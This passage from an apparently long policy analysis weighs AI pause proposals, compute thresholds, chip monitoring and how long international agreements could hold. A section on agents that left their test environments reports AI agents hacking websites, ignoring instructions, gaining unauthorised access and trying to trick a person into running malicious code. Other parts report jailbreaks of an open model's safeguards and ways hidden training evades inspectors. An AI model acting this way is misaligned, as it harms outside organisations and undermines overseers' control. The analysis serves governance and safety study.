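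A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), estimated that a year of better methods improves the most capable models about as much as a roughly sixfold increase in compute. It combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To measure how compute affects capability when the methods stay the same, it used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation comes in several sizes trained in the same way. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points whenever the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Among the most capable models, better methods added about 0.297 points a year. Achieving the same gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

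The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The second Llama generation alone gives an estimate of fourfold, and the third gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the third-generation result but found no good reason to discard it.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Because that estimate is in money, it also reflects falling hardware prices and should not go into a calculation about FLOP.

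All these rates describe the past, and progress may have sped up since. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss (error in predicting text) of 13 of its models on code excluded from their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But extra compute also reduces loss. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a lot of unused compute at about the same time. That would explain a sudden drop in loss without a lasting change in the rate of progress. Measures of what the models can do haven't shown a comparable acceleration, which is another reason to be cautious about concluding that progress has sped up.

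### Gains that depend on scale

A single annual rate implies that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by undoing a small modern language model's improvements one at a time. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total was still below 100, far short of 22,000.

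They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical training compute of notable models in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all the other improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved in a decade.

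The largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The 2024 study looked for the same effect in its historical data and found it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also ended their analysis at 2023 and left out the newer methods that reward a model for solving tasks.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that new methods help small training runs less than large ones, a halt is easier to enforce than average rates of algorithmic progress suggest. Anyone limited to small runs might also fail to recognise the important methods, because their advantage is hard to see at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The Plan A* variant, which restricts chips but not research, depends on this.

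But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. A treaty that banned large runs would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small ones. The runs that matter to a treaty are also not very small by historical standards. Gundlach and colleagues find their big gains at around 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's agreement would begin inspecting runs, so someone training just below that level could use the transformer's full advantage.

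Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect distorts AI companies' own estimates only slightly, because they probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier. In an example with invented numbers, holding compute at the previous year's level reduces a threefold gain to 2.5-fold. Davidson is considering a company whose compute stops growing, and a violator with a hundredth of the leader's compute would probably lose much more of the gain.

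### What this does to a threshold

Suppose research continues and its gains apply equally at every scale. The table shows how long it would take before a training run of 10²² FLOP produces a model as good as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today, and how much compute it would take to train a model that good after five years.

| Annual fall in compute needed | 10²² FLOP matches today's 10²⁴ after | Compute needed after five years |
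|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 6.2 years | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

If training algorithms became six times more efficient each year for five years, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could match the results of today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a little over two hours. If they improved threefold each year, it would take three days.

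A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not dangerous today, so it matters more how soon a developer could match the best current models within MIRI's cap. Matching a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would become possible after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. With a run of only 10²² FLOP, it would become possible after 8.4 or 5.1 years. If a dangerous AI needs a hundred times more compute than those Claude models did, a developer could build one within the cap after the same 8.4 or 5.1 years.

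As algorithms improve, any fixed threshold, including the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and Forethought's 10²⁷, becomes too high unless regulators keep lowering it. MAGIC would lower its limit to match, but after five years of sixfold annual improvement the limit would be about 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a day and a half. To enforce it, inspectors would have to find individual chips.

MIRI's agreement can last only if its research ban works. MIRI guesses that the ban would slow progress to a third of its current rate. A hundredfold reduction in the computing power needed for a dangerous AI would then take 13 years instead of 4.2, or eight instead of 2.6, depending on how fast progress is now. Aaron Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is more hopeful, informally estimating that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous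 level. If progress also fell to 10% of its current rate, a hundredfold reduction would take 26 to 42 years. But the people who kept working might be the most capable or the best funded, in which case progress would fall less than effort.

Plan A caps capability, so it doesn't depend on a fixed number of FLOP. But backslashN points out that Plan A would publish algorithmic progress on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to exploit it. Plan A doesn't search for clusters smaller than roughly 2,800 H100-equivalents, and one just below that size could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months. If compute requirements fell threefold a year until 2029, when the deal begins, that cluster could train a model as capable as a 2026 Claude model in about two weeks. This would defeat Plan A only if such a model, or one somewhat better, is dangerous. Nesov similarly says that everything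 depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need. Still, a covert project is easiest when the method is published and the final training run needs little compute, and another reader concludes that Plan A's pause could not last as long as planned.

Based on figures for early 2026, a 99% cut under Buterin's emergency switch would leave about 150,000 H100-equivalents running, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. The switch would therefore do much more to stop large-scale research than to stop someone repeating a known training run. His defensive measures, such as air filters and secure software, work however little compute an attacker needs. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban would also still apply, but officials would have to find the systems it bans.

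### Measuring results instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit wouldn't become outdated as algorithms improved, because better algorithms produce a lower loss. Developers can also watch the loss during training and stop before they reach the limit.

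Kaplan disclosed Anthropic's figures in reply to this proposal. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone might also encourage companies to do more of that later training, which could create its own alignment risks.

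Kaplan would instead test what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. This would probably be a better guide to danger than FLOP. But outsiders can't run these tests on a model they don't know about, so any agreement would still need a way to find hidden training.

### What inspectors can see

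Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 H100s. That many chips would need over three years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the computation needed for an equally good model fell tenfold, they could train it in under four months. A tenfold fall takes 2.1 years if requirements fall threefold a year, and 1.3 years if they fall sixfold. After a second tenfold fall, 100 chips could train the model in the same time, and Scher and colleagues think a site that small may be quite difficult to detect.

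A developer could also spread a training run across many small sites. Alexander puts the largest such run so far at 0.1% of frontier scale. If frontier scale means 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 10²³ FLOP, which is ten times the level at which MIRI's inspections would start and a tenth of its cap. So scattered training can't yet produce anything near a frontier model, but it is already large enough for inspection under the strictest proposal.

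Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor or control chips, and the ones available now work best on people who cooperate. Cloud companies' billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover a government's own data centre or a customer who splits the work between several companies. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic, but it is less accurate when training is spread across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their training.

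Electricity use is harder to hide at a large site, but training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, took only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what 120 American homes use. You also can't tell AI training from weather modelling using power data alone, and nobody has published how often this kind of monitoring would raise false alarms.

A meter inside each chip would help much more. An H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, so the chip's owner can access them through its software. One alternative is a separate processor, in a sealed case, that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. Another is to spread thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each of which blocks further computation when its allowance runs out. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that such mechanisms would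 take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

That adds up to five and a half to eight years. Even on the faster schedule, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold at the threefold rate and 19,000-fold at the sixfold rate. Older chips without meters would then be far more useful to a violator than they are now. Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering with the meters to leave evidence that inspectors could find, as with the seals they use on nuclear material, even if the meters could be defeated.

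Governments could check what declared companies are doing without waiting for new chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every use of its chips and publish how much goes to making AI more capable. In their example, an agreement to slow down reduces that share from 66% to 20%. They admit that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to show whether a company has slowed down, but not to rule out a single forbidden run, since 6% of a million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks.

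### Checking a research ban

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Someone doing research in secret would still eventually need to run a larger test, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, this is especially true for the most important ideas.

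Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban, including whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Some have a good record in other fields. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. The evidence for others is weaker. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so. American intelligence agencies screen their staff with lie detectors, although scientists have not established that the machines are reliable for this.

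At a declared company, an AI system could review all the code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that it saw all the code and wasn't tricked. They would also have to trust it not to sabotage the review, even though the treaty is meant to guard against misaligned AI.

These methods could probably make it difficult for a known company to violate a ban on a large scale. They would be much less reliable against a government that hides a small team, or academics working on a new idea with a few chips. Automating research makes this worse, because anyone can copy an AI system that does research, and a small one may run on consumer hardware. Scher sees one advantage in automation, since constant surveillance of AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of human researchers.

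### If the next design needs less compute

Progress has been less steady than an annual rate suggests. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the single change from LSTMs to transformers. Another change of that size could come at any time, and its effect on each plan would depend on whether it helped small or large training runs more.

If someone found a design that needed a thousandth of the compute, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²³, and 16 H100s could train it in about ten weeks. MIRI's agreement would then depend almost entirely on its research ban. The stricter draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might do better because it covers research into other kinds of AI. MAGIC would have to lower its limit a thousandfold immediately and find every cluster that could exceed the new limit. If MAGIC's own scientists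 had made the discovery, MAGIC might be able to keep it secret, whereas under Plan A it would normally be published. Plan A's regulators would have to recognise the danger before publication, because auditing large data centres would no longer be enough.

If a rival could train a dangerous AI in an ordinary office building, states relying on MAIM would have little left to threaten. A US ban would still make the system illegal, and the tools for "pacing" would still work on companies that reported their research honestly, but neither would help find a secret developer. Buterin's defences would remain useful, but cheap copies would follow the first dangerous model almost immediately, leaving hardly any of the delay that Toner's adaptation buffer depends on.

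A design that worked better with more compute, as the transformer did, would have nearly the opposite effect. It would most benefit the biggest data centres, which are the ones inspectors can find and saboteurs can attack.

Some changes also move computation from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning at length before answering improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, at a much higher cost per answer. A cap on training FLOP doesn't cover the computation these models do while answering, but limits on chips would. This favours plans that track hardware, such as MIRI's agreement and Plan A, over those that count only the size of a training run.

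## How many could build it, and where the danger comes from

Who a limit on chips or training runs should cover depends on where the danger comes from, and how hard the limit is to enforce depends on how many developers there are. Researchers have measured how far some developers lag behind others, but those figures are easily mistaken for a count of developers.

### Months behind

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the US, according to Epoch AI. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range: four to 14). Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be closer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached about three months earlier. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on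 cyber* put the gap at six to seven months in October.

These figures seem to conflict, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, and China can't be seven months behind on an index if a Chinese model is three months behind on it the same day. The figures differ partly because the seven months is an average over several years, while Raschka's figure describes one day. A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

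The choice of test may matter even more. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's own results showed it level with American models that were about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were not public, so developers had less opportunity to train for them. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% on an unpublished programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

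The eight-month gap meant a big difference in ability. On CAISI's overall scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

A model can also be close to the frontier in general but far behind in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at its release on Raschka's measure, but it scored only 32.2% on a test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The cybersecurity gap is therefore the better measure for anyone worried about hacking, although Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores behind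 it come from only a few tests.

Test scores can make the gap between models look small. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The practical effect of a lag depends on how fast the leader is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, and that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. By these estimates, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, they could handle tasks 256 times as long.

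All these comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap could be larger than the published one, or smaller if Chinese companies are also holding models back.

### From months to a number of developers

A lag compares the best model in one group with the best in another, so China would be seven months behind whether it had one capable company or 20.

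It has at least four. Epoch AI's data show that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each released a model in 2025 that beat GPT-4 with less than a quarter of its training compute. Z.ai trained one of about the same size. Each of these runs took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At MIRI's rough price of $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the final run would cost at most about $5 million. Thousands of companies could afford that, but few have produced a comparable model, so something other than the price of the final run must be limiting the number.

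Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, enough for 150 sites with 10,000 each. Most of those chips are presumably in use for other work, but China clearly has enough for more than a few developers. Expertise and the cost of failed experiments probably limit the number of developers more than chips do, and both are smaller obstacles when the leading developers publish their methods.

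Many more people can run a model than can build one. In its review of 2025, Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, counted four substantive providers of closed models and described a much more crowded field of open ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year. A capability that only four companies have today could therefore be on home computers next year, even if no other company has reached the frontier by then.

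### Terrorists and criminals

A terrorist group is unlikely to train its own frontier model when it can use somebody else's. The users are therefore the people to stop, and developers matter mainly because they supply the models. A single careless developer may be enough to give such a group access.

Trusted builders help as long as nobody else has the capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and let only selected defenders use it. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within five months, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong cyberattack abilities. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple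 techniques that all failed against Claude.

They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But CAISI, which has no product to sell, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese laboratory had done this before. The delay helped, but screening on Z.ai's own service doesn't prevent misuse by someone who runs the model elsewhere.

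Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At that price, deterrence has to work on a very large number of people. It can work on criminals who want to stay out of prison and enjoy their money, if the police can identify them, but it hardly works on terrorists.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the cyber risk from open models after a wave of serious software flaws became public in October. He still thought the rush to fix them seemed to show the system was working. His view and Anthropic's are compatible if defenders make good use of the months before an open-weight release.

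### A rival state

If the fear is that another country will use AI to dominate, there are very few actors to control, perhaps only the US and China. Relying on trusted builders doesn't solve the problem, because the company Washington trusts most may be the one Beijing fears most. Deterrence is more promising against governments than against terrorists, because governments have more to lose.

The gap in months matters most for this danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that what a country wants from an agreement may depend sensitively on how far ahead the leader is. It assumes that the US will stay about seven months ahead of China. But the two governments may not agree on the figure, and they could fail to reach a deal even if both are sincere. An American official who read DeepSeek's own test results would see a rival two months behind and might think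 a pause too risky. A Chinese official who read CAISI's results would see an eight-month gap and might suspect that a pause was meant to make it permanent.

It would help if both governments accepted the same tests, including some that no developer had seen. But they would also have to test unreleased models, because a government would be most likely to use those in a bid for dominance.

### A developer who seizes power

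A company or government might build an AI that works as intended and use it to take control of a country. In that case, the people to stop are the builders, including those who look trustworthy. Reducing the number of developers makes this danger worse, though it usually helps against terrorists.

A lag as short as Raschka's three months therefore raises the risk of misuse but lowers the risk of concentrated power. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, a would-be dictator's opponents will have one too. This protection is limited, because the would-be dictator could use a much better model that its developer had never released. The opponents would also need enough chips to run theirs, and if progress became very fast, even a three-month lag might leave them too far behind.

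Courts, legislators, employees and foreign governments can deter a developer who is still preparing to take power, but they may have no way to punish one who has succeeded. Someone outside the small group in charge must therefore be able to see what its AI systems are doing. An international project or a security-cleared laboratory could keep its models from terrorists and still not meet this requirement, if the same few people controlled both the system and the information about it.

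### A system its builders can't control

If the danis misalignment, a halt has to cover everyone who could build a sufficiently capable system, however good their intentions. At first this may be only the few companies at the frontier, but others will reach the same level later. Stopping only the leaders would delay the danger by as long as the others are behind, plus any extra time they need because they have nobody to copy.

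Developers who fear misalignment themselves need little deterring. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated might still stop because of prison, sanctions or sabotage.

MAGIC's exemption, like any plan that would let the most careful companies continue, relies on a trusted builder to make its system safe or else wait. Nobody can test this assumption on superintelligence, but current AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now provide some evidence.

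### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The European Commission is investigating an earlier incident, from May, in which thousands of the company's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews' reporting.

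Britain's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in tests, where agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). The security company Irregular found that a non-American model, GLM-5.3, also violated instructions in some of its tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

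Judging by these incidents, an agent with an ordinary goal, such as completing an assignment, can cause serious trouble if it treats the rules as obstacles. The incidents don't show that the agents wanted power.

Anthropic's research gives some idea of how far training can correct this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training models on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why.

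Training on cases that closely resembled the test worked less well, improving the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

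A pessimist would conclude that even careful developers can't yet ensure safe behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have more experience with such systems than almost anyone, and both lost control of agents within a few months. The research also suggests that a company could train a model against a known fault, see its test score improve, and release it with the fault still present in untested situations.

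An optimist would point out that people found all of these faults while the systems were still weak enough to correct. Companies disclosed some of them, and government testers found others. Kutasov and colleagues also found which kinds of training carry over better, and developers can use that knowledge. Many technologies have become safer through this kind of trial and error.

Both readings fit what has happened so far. The optimist is probably right about present systems, as long as faults remain visible and developers fix their causes. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and it would fail with a future system that could hide its faults or resist correction, where mistakes would be most dangerous. The evidence is strong enough to reject a plan that leaves a trusted builder unsupervised, but it doesn't show that alignment will take decades, which is what the longest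 proposed halts allow for.

Outside supervision is still at an early stage. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and it may open formal investigations in December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these cases. Some argue that its research exemption applies to models in testing, the stage at which some of these agents escaped.

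### The main fear behind each plan

| Plan | Main fear | Other dangers it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Misalignment | Misuse, rival states, concentrated power |
| MAGIC | Misalignment, made worse by a race | Misuse, dominance by one country |
| Plan A | Misalignment | Seizure of power, a rival's covert project |
| MAIM and the rest of *Superintelligence Strategy* | A rival state's dominance | Misalignment, terrorism |
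| d/acc | Misuse and concentrated power | Misalignment, with a compute pause as a fallback |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Misalignment | Corporate power, help with weapons |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Automated research that outruns human control | Left open by the signatories |

Most of the plans address several dangers, and measures against one can make another worse. Publishing research, as Plan A proposes, makes it harder to seize power but also helps covert projects. MAGIC's secrets are easier to keep, which hinders covert projects, but if a small group captured the only developer, nobody else would have a comparable AI to oppose that group with. Buterin wants many people to have capable AI so that they can defend themselves, but this means some attackers will have it too.

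Mixed motives also affect who signs and who complies. Finke lists extinction, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the dangers that might bring countries into an agreement. He points out that the countries would have to agree on why they were limiting AI before they could judge whether the danger had passed. They might also disagree about violations. A government that fears only its rival may overlook a covert project in a friendly country, while one that fears misalignment would want to stop that project as urgently as it would an enemy's.

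A plan designed for one danger may also miss the actors behind another. MIRI's agreement, MAGIC's training ban and Plan A would all leave GLM-5.3 on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it, including any criminals. Officials enforcing the bans on possession in Miotti's draft treaty and the Sanders-Casar bill would have to search for copies of a file rather than for data centres.

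## How long an agreement can hold

Somebody has to keep enforcing a limit until the danger has passed, whether it applies to chips, training runs or copies of a file. MIRI thinks this could take decades. Plan A allows about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. Buterin's emergency pause would last a year or two, and MAIM has no end date.

### Where the durations come from

The durations differ mainly because people would use the time differently. Buterin wants a year or two of urgent work on defences, and doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment during the pause. That is long enough only if the defences mostly need effort and money. Coinlive reports that one critic called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but said almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

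Plan A needs longer because researchers would first have to build AI systems that they could trust to work on alignment. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes alignment as probably solvable, but not in three months. Once researchers had those systems, they would use them to design something provably safe. The plan takes eleven years if things go fairly well, but the pause could continue indefinitely if the design work failed.

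Scher and colleagues are much less confident that AI systems can do this work. They would lift the limits only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to do the development.

MAIM can't have an end date, because a government that stopped threatening sabotage would invite the attempt it had been deterring. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that a slowdown in the US alone could gain at most a year or so before China caught up, whereas an international agreement might gain years or even decades.

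*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), assumes that a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Three years would reduce it to about 5%. If a year of research removed only a tenth of the danger, the same reduction would take 29 years. Someone who thinks alignment is easy enough for the faster rate can therefore reasonably support a short pause, but someone who expects the slower rate needs something like MIRI's agreement.

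In Gan's simulation, an open race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A joint pause of one year lowers that to 27%, two years to 7% and three years to 2.3%. But these figures assume that the first country to build AI better than any human scientist can then make its rival's AI safe too. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79%.

If superintelligence would otherwise arrive within a year or two, people need a long agreement because they have so little time without one. But such fast progress also makes a long agreement harder to keep.

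### The shrinking response window

Gan's main question is how long two rivals could keep up a pause that either might secretly break. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind it. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances according to this equation:

dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − F_B, 0)

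F_B is the follower's capability, F is the leader's, and t is time in months, so dF_B/dt is the follower's progress per month. Everything before the plus sign is progress from the follower's own research. a is the initial speed of that research for a country at 0 on the scale, and e^(γt) is the growth of the country's research capacity, at a rate γ, as it acquires more chips. φ(F_B) is the productivity of research assisted by AI of capability F_B, and dividing by φ(0) compares it with productivity at 0. Research at a capability of 1 is ten times as fast as at 0 with the same compute.

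The rest of the equation is diffusion, Gan's term for what the follower learns from the leader. F − F_B is the gap between them, and δ is the fraction of that gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6%. The "max" sets diffusion to zero once the follower has caught up, since there is no leader left to learn from.

In Gan's example, the follower starts at −0.058. Its own research adds about 0.0014 a month and diffusion from the leader adds about 0.0062, so 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes and the follower relies increasingly on its own slow research, so it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

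If both countries pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but both keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every year. A follower that waits before cheating therefore starts with the same capability it had when the pause began, but can do research faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.74 months after two. If the leader can restart its research immediately, this catch-up time is its response window.

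### What it costs to deter cheating

As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster. In Gan's example, each country values a joint pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0, and successful cheating at 3.2. A country caught cheating ends up in a race. If the average detection rate for a secret project is m per month, inspectors' chance of catching it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

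A 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating, because the cheat's average payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, no better than keeping the agreement. As the window shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to maintain that chance. But a pause is worth only 1.5 more to each of them than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. They reach this limit in month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. After that, both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

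| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader takes a month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |

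Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore worth more to both countries. The 31.8-month figure depends on the length of the pause, which is three years in the example. From 31.8 months on, the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up.

A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that weighs its payoffs as Gan supposes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of going undetected. That might be tolerable if the only danger is a temporary Chinese or American lead, but it is hard to accept if the secret project could produce a misaligned superintelligence. Cutting the chance of going undetected to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

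### Applying the model to Plan A

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Gan's equation implies that cooperation would end after about three years even if monitoring cost half of what Gan assumes. By month 60, the follower could catch up in little more than a month. For cooperation to last the full 60 months, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

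These dates are not forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and calls the game's other inputs illustrative. With the much higher risks from the underlying scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower.

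That problem arises because restarting the race is the only punishment in the model. Under Plan A, a government could destroy a cheat's data centres, and MIRI's agreement allows sanctions and air strikes. Harsher punishments would deter cheating with less monitoring, if governments were willing to carry them out.

Gan's results also aren't independent support for the AI Futures Project's views, since several inputs come from the project's August post. These include an American lead of four to eight months, a year for China to catch up after a US halt, and 18 months from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. Nobody has measured the 81% share for diffusion, which follows largely from the lead and the catch-up time. In a simpler version of the model, the share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. If China relies more on its own research, a pause gives the US less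 time than Gan calculates.

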